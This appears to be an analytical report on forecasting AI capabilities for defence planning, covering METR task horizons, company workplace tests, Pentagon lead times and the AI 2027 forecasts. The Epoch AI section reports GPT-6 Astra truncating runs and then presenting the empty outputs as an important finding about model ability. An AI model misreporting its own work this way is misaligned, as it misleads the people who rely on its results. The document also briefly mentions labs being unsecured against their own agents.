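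The low ratios probably arise because tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit the agent. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake once every 20 hours on average in half of all tasks, and once every 30 minutes in the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each half, but across all the tasks its 50% horizon is about 82 minutes and its 80% horizon about 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The badly suited half shortens the 80% horizon, and the well-suited half keeps up the success rate on long tasks.

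Evidence from GPT-5 supports this explanation. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, fewer than 2% of tasks would have had six successes in a row.

If an agent's failures were spread evenly over time, a manager could split long jobs into short pieces and check the work after each. But if failures depend mainly on the kind of task, it is more useful to learn which jobs the agent can do and give the rest to people.

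Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not address reliability at all. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Marcus seems right about how people should use the numbers, and METR seems right that better ones are hard to get. Extrapolating a 99% horizon from the existing data gives very different results depending on the assumed curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate gives about four minutes, while a logistic curve through its published 50% and 80% horizons gives about seven seconds.

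### Longer and messier tests

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample. Much of the argument draws on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every answer, no other agents compete or cooperate, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake, all conditions under which armed forces seldom work.

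Training can also distort the results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them hacking contests, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A company could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar contests. The larger set makes this harder, but companies will still train models on software work that programs can check, because it is valuable and easy to train on. A rising horizon may partly reflect what companies choose to train for.

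On November 20, 2026, METR responded to several of these problems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

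In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason for these results is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is simple when a program can run the model's code and check whether it works, but much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

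Measuring the length of task that AI agents can complete is getting harder, partly because good tests now cost so much. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. METR can instead estimate how long the tasks take people, but then the part of the scale used for the best models depends on opinion. People also often disagree about whether a month's work was done well, even when a human did it.

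METR is therefore trying measures that don't need a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one from July 2026, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

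Another approach is to measure how much a model helps a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone had the same task, so easier work can't explain the newer model's advantage. But a pilot on a single task is weak evidence about other kinds of research.

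### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Companies can also study how agents perform on the work employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' coding-agent sessions would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may well have been the vaguest ones. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

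In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Time a human would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Among broader categories, they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

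The rise since March is hard to interpret because researchers chose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that changes in those choices could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For example, if researchers gave agents only monitoring and the kind of coding with a 25% success rate, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 60% would raise overall success from 36% to 57%, even if the agents had not improved.

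The figures could also understate the improvement, because people who find that an agent can handle easy jobs tend to give it harder ones. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. A four-hour job in October may therefore have been harder than a four-hour job in March.

Agents that fail at half of their tasks can still be very useful. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Failure is a small problem when a researcher can start four agents at once, check the results and discard the bad ones, but a much larger one when checking takes as long as doing the work or when the agent's first mistake can't be undone.

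In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. Both statements can be true because the intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction, while the table shows unaided success on whatever researchers asked for.

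### Naam's critique of the benchmark

Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real work tasks that agents can complete. He calculated that the 80% task horizon in October was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Benchmark-based estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, 33 and 41 times as long as his figures.

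A rough check of OpenAI's results suggests that success falls off gradually with task length in real work too. If its two groups of tasks had typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through the October success rates of 46% and 35% has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.12, close to the ratios for the two Opus models. However, the curve is based on only two points, which don't include Naam's adjustment.

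The thirtyfold figure relies on a benchmark horizon that is itself extrapolated, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. At 50%, the gap is about sevenfold, with 16 hours against 2.2. These comparisons somewhat understate the gap, since Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI was using in October.

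The two sides also base task times on different people. METR times newcomers, while a company's own staff already know their code and tools. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast, and says forecasters had expected a gap of about this size. If the full factor of ten applied, the factor of 33 would fall to about three. That remainder could easily come from vague instructions and missing background, which METR deliberately keeps out of its tasks.

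Naam's further claim that the gap is growing has weaker support. It rests on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, a short period in which researchers may have been giving the agents harder work. Determining whether the gap grew or the work got harder would require testing each new model on the same set of realistic tasks.

Naam is nevertheless right about the main point, and METR largely agrees. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. For well-specified software, the benchmark may even underestimate agents, since they have written a web browser and a compiler, both flawed, that would take a person many weeks. A 33-fold error in the horizon is five doublings, or nearly two years at METR's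 rate of one doubling every 131 days. Anyone forecasting a date for agents should therefore specify the kind of work and use data from that work where they exist.

### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI built a test from its own staff's work and judges the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

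Hong and colleagues treat a score of 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised all of the work. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so the score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to automating the job. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgement or on picking up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer had made a simple one.

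GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake. While running a small experiment on other models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A careless reader would have believed this, and checking the final document for errors of grammar or arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

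*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none of them met the standard for an employee either.

Models score even lower on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best-performing model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources.

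Scores like this depend heavily on the marking rule. If one missed requirement counts as complete failure, a worker who meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only 12% of tasks with 20 requirements. Many human employees would also do badly under this rule. The 3% score is good evidence that people should check the model's work before sending it out, but the work could still be useful.

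Epoch's test has a different bias, which will make progress look slower than it is. Hong and colleagues have removed one task so far, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will cover only the work that AI still can't do, and it could stay near 65% while models take over most of the office's work. The list of removed tasks would then be a better guide to progress than the score.

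## Why governments ask for forecasts at several planning horizons

Test scores and task horizons describe what AI can do now and how fast it has been improving. Senator Rounds's July 2025 bill required little more than that, directing the committee to analyse the "current trajectory" of AI. In December, the U.S. Congress asked instead for the "forecasted trajectory" across multiple planning horizons, which is much harder to produce.

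METR estimates that the best models' task horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If this current trajectory continued for five more years, the task horizon would grow by a factor of more than 15,000, and a 12-hour horizon would become roughly 90 years of full-time work. Past growth doesn't establish how likely that is, so a forecaster has to judge the probability of this path and of slower and faster ones.

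Congress similarly changed the duty to assess adversaries. Rounds wanted the committee to assess adversaries' "trajectory" towards the goal of AGI. The final text covers their "possible" trajectories in any use of AI "across various time horizons", with AGI as only one item. This seems an improvement, since a country that never tries to build AGI could still field a very dangerous swarm of drones.

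The law contains no explanation of these changes, but another addition suggests one. Rounds asked for "measurable goals", and Congress added that the goals should support decisions on "resourcing, programming and budgeting". "Programming" is the Pentagon's term for deciding what to fund over the next five years. People who buy software, plan budgets and design ships have to make decisions at different lengths of time before the results arrive, so a forecast for a single date can't serve them all.

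### How far ahead each decision looks

The lead time of a decision is the time between making it and getting the result. A forecast has to reach at least that far ahead, and usually further, because the government then has to live with the result for years.

Software has the shortest lead time. An office that subscribes to an AI model can switch to a better one within months if its contract allows, so it rarely needs a forecast for more than a year or two. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense gave preference to a special buying route for software that uses small, frequent releases. But software can also take much longer: the Pentagon spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion developing a new control system for its GPS satellites before the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended in late 2025 that it be cancelled, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

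The Pentagon plans its annual budget about two years ahead. In December 2026 it is finishing its request for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. The president must send that request to Congress by February 1, 2027, one day after the committee's report is due. Congress could still change the request in response to the report, but the first budget the Pentagon can build around the report starts in October 2028. Most of 2028 will have passed by then, so a forecast for that year would be little use for planning that budget.

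The five-year spending plan covers the year of the request and the four after it, so the current one should run to September 2032. Officials told GAO that the department had sent Congress one recent budget request without such a plan. Even with a plan, the department tends to commit money too soon. Legis1 reports that GAO found programmes have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need, and then have a reason to spend it quickly so that nobody moves it elsewhere. For example, GAO found that after three attempts in eight years to develop augmented-reality headgear, the Army had nearly 10,000 sets that don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

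Planning a data centre requires a forecast of similar length. Stanley says the Pentagon has been used to waiting three to five years for computing infrastructure. The electricity supply can take another three to five years if the site needs a new power station or a stronger grid connection.

Doctrine, the armed forces' agreed way of fighting, depends on people as well as manuals. Writers can revise a manual in a year or two. But a lieutenant who joins the Army in 2027 will typically be ready to command a battalion around 2044, and may still trust or overrule software out of habits that instructors taught in the first few years of service.

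Major weapons take the longest to buy. Of the 75 major programmes GAO reviewed, 43 had delivered a first usable version, taking 132 months (11 years) on average. Another 17 are scheduled to take 149 months, so a typical programme that started in January 2027 would deliver in mid-2039. GAO thinks this schedule is optimistic, because several programmes have postponed their tests but not their delivery dates, and others have no delivery date. These figures count from a programme's formal launch. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) points out that two decades is common when counting from the first concept.

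The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, which programmes should complete within five years. It works best for technology that already exists. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full production in under five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that joined between 2018 and 2025 entered with immature technology, and many of those struggled to finish it in time.

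Governments can cope with long lead times by depending less on forecasts. The Pentagon usually fixes a weapon's requirements before design begins, so engineers in 2039 may be installing what an officer thought useful in 2027. GAO recommends letting requirements change as the work proceeds and building weapons from parts with standard connections, so that a new computer can replace an old one without a redesign of the whole vehicle. Designers then have to guess only how much space and electricity the computers of 2039 will need, not what they will do.

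### One forecast and four decisions

Suppose the committee forecasts when AI agents will be able to run a brigade's supplies in the field for a month without human correction. It gives a 10% chance within two years, 35% within five and 75% within twelve, which leaves 25% for later or never. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

An official can use these probabilities to decide whether to prepare. Let p be the chance that the agents arrive in time, G the net gain from preparing if they do, and C the loss from preparing if they don't. Preparing is worthwhile on average when p × G > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently, when p > C / (C + G).

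| Decision | Loss if agents are late | Gain if they arrive in time | Break-even chance | Forecast | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start testing agents on exercises now | $4 million | $96 million | 4% | 10% in two years | Yes |
| Reserve data-centre space for them | $60 million | $140 million | 30% | 35% in five years | Yes, narrowly |
| Design a command vehicle with no seats for supply staff | $400 million | $100 million | 80% | 75% in twelve years | No |
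| Design the same vehicle with removable seats | $20 million | $80 million | 20% | 75% in twelve years | Yes |

Testing is the most urgent action even though it rests on the lowest probability, because it costs little and being unprepared would cost a lot. Leaving out the vehicle's seats isn't justified even at the highest probability, because putting them back later would cost so much. The decisions about the data centre and the seats are both close. If the committee cut its five-year figure from 35% to 25%, the official should drop the data centre reservation. If it raised its twelve-year figure from 75% to 85%, leaving out the seats would become worthwhile on average, though removable seats would still be the better choice.

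If the chance of arrival stays the same from year to year between the fifth year and the twelfth, there is a 50% chance of arrival within about seven years. An official who heard only "about seven years" might well skip the tests, not reserve the space and leave out the seats, all of which would be mistakes.

The probabilities also change as time passes without the agents arriving. If they haven't arrived after two years, the chance that they will arrive by the original five-year mark falls from 35% to 28%, because the committee has to remove the 10% it assigned to those two years and divide the remaining 25% by 90%. A forecast therefore needs regular revision even in years without news, which is difficult for a committee that has to report only once.

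The same figures lead to different decisions when the agents belong to an adversary. Suppose they could also run cyberattacks on the brigade's supplies, and a defence takes five years to build. If the Pentagon starts today, there is a 35% chance that the attackers will be ready before the defence is. If it waits two years to see how the technology develops, the chance rises to about 50%. A defender therefore has to prepare for the early date, even though a buyer could often wait for the likely one. That is a good reason for Congress to have asked about adversaries separately. The worry is older than modern AI. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recounts how a Pentagon official argued in 2005 that the potential for surprise was growing as the rest of the world learned more.

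### What other bodies offer instead of probabilities

Other governments and international bodies have mostly avoided numbers like these. The OECD's work on AI trajectories to 2030 describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The OECD treats all four as plausible and does not estimate how likely each one is.

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios that were also set in 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, how safe it is, who controls it, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. One describes advanced systems that behave unpredictably, and another is called "AI Disappoints". The office presented the scenarios as a way to test policies and did not assign them probabilities.

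The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, likewise considers it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, continue, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The report outlines these possibilities without developing them into full scenarios, and it also gives no probabilities for them.

NATO's science and technology organisation looks much further ahead, from 2025 to 2045, because its members buy ships and aircraft. Its report mainly surveys broad trends, including a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. It gives no probabilities or competing scenarios for how fast AI will advance.

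Scenarios help officials find plans that depend on a single outcome. A navy that wanted to close its supply school could ask what it would do if AI fell short of expectations, and would probably keep the school. But officials can't use four scenarios without probabilities to judge whether the chance of an outcome exceeds a 30% break-even point. Readers tend to supply their own odds, often by treating the scenarios as equally likely or by picking the middle one. Three of the four bodies also look no further than 2030, which is far enough for a software buyer but nearly useless to someone designing a vehicle for 2039.

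An official who has to sign a contract is assuming some probability, even if it is never stated. It is better to write that probability down where others can criticise it, though caution about giving a number is understandable because a number can look more certain than it is.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Whether a twelve-year forecast is worth making depends partly on how quickly accuracy falls with time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics, wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examines the scores behind this remark and finds a smaller drop than it suggests. Experts' probabilities differed from what happened by an average of about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead, and about 16 points on longer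 questions, mostly three to five years ahead. The experts were weak at telling likely events from unlikely ones even on the shorter questions, where their forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 13% on the longer ones.

Forecasts of military technology have been checked over longer horizons and appear to have been much more accurate. Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020. They condensed five very different sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer, into 81 statements. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. A statement counted as true if anyone in the world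 had tested a finished system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally.

The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) found a similar split in experts' 1967 forecasts for the year 2000. About 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI, which also runs on computers and has trends to follow.

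The 0.76 is probably too high. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to score and turned cautious ones ("possible, if research succeeds") into plain predictions, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters were suitably confident. They also did not count important technologies that all five sources missed. They admit this is a serious gap, since an army can suffer more from a weapon it never thought of than from one that arrives late. Some of the statements also contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another expected none on any aircraft or ground vehicle.

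Other studies give far lower figures. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and planning horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti give that study's success rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

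Much of the gap between 76% and 14% comes from differences in scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, because the technology existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule the forecast fails, because the technology had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. The stricter rule is more useful for planning a defence, because a defence timed for 2020 would be 15 years late.

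In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same 30% rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, chose 17 documents on technology, population, energy, the economy and other subjects, one of which contained no forecasts of its own. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts from the other 16, could check 435 and analysed 423.

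Success rates varied surprisingly little with how far ahead the forecasts looked. They were 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for more than 20, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. But the 30% rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts, three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a 30-year one. The similar success rates therefore mean that errors, measured in years, grew roughly in proportion to the forecast's length.

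Method seemed to matter more:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 49% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 31% |
| Asking experts | 17% |
| Random guess | 21% |

This table is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 document and all the trends without numbers came from one NASA report. The differences in accuracy may therefore reflect the documents rather than the methods. Mullins also concludes that every method beats a random guess, even though the experts scored lower than guessing would. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing. It did not show this for the experts, but that doesn't mean they did better.

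Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. It doubts the figure for random guesses, and it found that the scoring sometimes counted good forecasts as wrong. In 1978, for example, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, so the prediction seems decent for one made 12 years ahead. Mullins's team marked it wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, too early for the 30% rule. Open Philanthropy also notes that old forecasts rarely included probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. The committee could easily avoid that problem by publishing its probabilities.

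An earlier and larger study for the Pentagon, which Mullins led in 2012, checked 1,055 technology forecasts and again found that forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that, in this line of research, experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while forecasts based on measured trends were better at predicting when. The committee could therefore ask experts which capabilities to put in its table and use trends to help date them. For AI agents, though, METR's trend goes back only to models released in 2019, so it covers less time than the Pentagon takes to deliver a typical major weapon.

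## What current forecasts say and how they are made

Forecasters mostly predict when future AI will arrive by extending a measured trend, modeling how AI companies make progress, or asking experts. Forecasts made with these methods in 2026 gave dates from 2027 to 2050. The dates differ partly because the forecasters were predicting different events. For example, an agent that completes month-long programming tasks with a 50% success rate is far less capable than a machine that outperforms almost every professional.

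### Extending the trend in task horizons

The simplest forecast for agents needs a starting task horizon h, a target T and a doubling time D. The wait is then

D × log₂(T / h)

where the logarithm counts the doublings needed to get from h to T. A convenient target is a work-month of about 167 hours, which is a year of 2,000 working hours divided by 12.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% task horizon of about 12 hours. The target of one work-month is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* puts METR's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (METR published about 131 in January). At that rate, agents would reach the target after 490 days, in June 2027. At the slower rate since 2019, one doubling every 197 days, they would reach it in February 2028.

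Those dates are for agents that fail half the time. At an 80% success rate, the model's task horizon was only about 70 minutes, so it would have to double 7.2 times to reach a work-month.

| Starting point, February 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success | 3.8 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 70 minutes at 80% success | 7.2 | August 2028 | December 2029 |

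Choosing the slower trend delays the date by eight months at 50% success and 16 months at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by 14 months on the fast trend and 22 months on the slow one. The required reliability therefore matters more than the choice between these two trends, though people argue much more about the trend. METR's faster doubling time of 89 days since 2024 gives January 2027 at 50% success and November 2027 at 80%. When that trend is included, the choice of trend matters about as much as the reliability.

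The dates for 50% success change little with newer data. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a task horizon of about 16 hours, and starting from there gives June 2027 and February 2028. The dates for 80% success move earlier, to April 2028 and May 2029. These dates start from METR's estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for the model's 80% task horizon, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That estimate is lower than the four hours Naam reported but far above 70 minutes.

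The forecast date also depends on noise in the starting point. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. On the 129-day trend, the low end gives November 2027 and the high end gives July 2026, which has already passed. The kind of work affects the date even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated a 16-minute task horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI in October 2026. From that starting point, the same trend reaches a work-month at 80% success only in January 2030.

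All of this assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. Growth has since been faster than the long-run trend. It could slow again if the recent speed came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning, which can't keep taking a larger share of companies' computing power forever. It could also speed up if AI does more of the research, and estimating that effect requires a model of how the research works.

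### "AI 2027" and the model behind it

The best-known forecast of this kind is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates programming and then uses its AI to automate the rest of AI research. This produces an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that it soon far surpasses people. The scenario has two endings, one of them disastrous.

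Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, though 2027 was still the single most likely year. A forecast with a long tail of late dates usually has a median later than its most likely year. Many readers nonetheless took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. An official who wanted an even chance of being ready in time would have planned for 2028, or later based on some of the other authors' forecasts.

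In December 2025 the group published a new model with three stages. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists these as automating coding, automating research taste (the ability to choose experiments worth running), and the intelligence explosion. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the methods. The group estimates how much effective compute each milestone requires and simulates when a leading company will have it.

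The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder milestone, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project first estimated its date by extending METR's trend, but was never sure what task horizon the milestone corresponds to. In mid-2026 the group added two methods. One extends the leading AI company's revenue to the level the group would expect once the company had an Automated Coder. The other, which the group prefers, extends "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

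The simple version of the uplift method is

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where u₀ is the uplift today, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed that AI adds, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The added part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the milestone arrives in spring 2028.

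The present uplift affects this result less than one might expect. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because it is based on a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. Starting there cuts the uplift above 1 by a factor of 25 but delays the Automated Coder by only about two years, to spring 2030. The doubling time is harder to defend. It comes mostly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The authors suspect that employees overestimate their uplift, and the mix of respondents differed between the two surveys.

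All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak support, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### How the group's dates moved

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to news stories that had misread their group's revisions. Overall, the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows.

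AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the change came from data, including METR's new task set and the results for Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

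Part of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came from his own judgement. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% task horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered this to one year. At four months per doubling, that brings the forecast forward by about six months. Even so, a horizon that starts at 70 minutes and keeps doubling at that rate would not reach one work-year until September 2029. The mid-2028 median therefore depends on growth speeding up as well as on the measured trend.

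The authors also adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. He did the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone; he chose 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

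Since mid-2026, all of these dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This helps in comparing technical opinions, but a planner also needs to know how likely a deliberate slowdown is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown by all leading laboratories, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

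### How the scenario has fared

"AI 2027" gives detailed month-by-month predictions, which makes it unusually easy to check. Progress in its first months was slower than it predicted. In August 2025, forum users in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by the end of the month, when the best model had about 75%. One of the scenario's curves also showed the 80% task horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but the best model that year reached about 55 minutes.

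By mid-2026 the scenario was matching events more closely. The AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on the measures used. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. American models led Chinese ones by about six months in the scenario and by about seven months on Epoch AI's index.

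The predictions about governments and institutions did worse. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but it had not done so. OpenBrain is also secure against major criminal hackers by then, while the authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which hardly rose in the survey they had chosen to measure it. For the Pentagon, the error about China is probably the most important, since an adversary's decisions can matter as much as the technology.

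### When AI speeds up AI research

Suppose each doubling of the task horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 129 days. The 7.2 doublings from 70 minutes to a work-month then take 683 days instead of 924, which moves the forecast from August 2028 to December 2027. The doubling times add up to a finite total, 129 / 0.1 = 1,290 days, so the task horizon would become infinite in August 2029.

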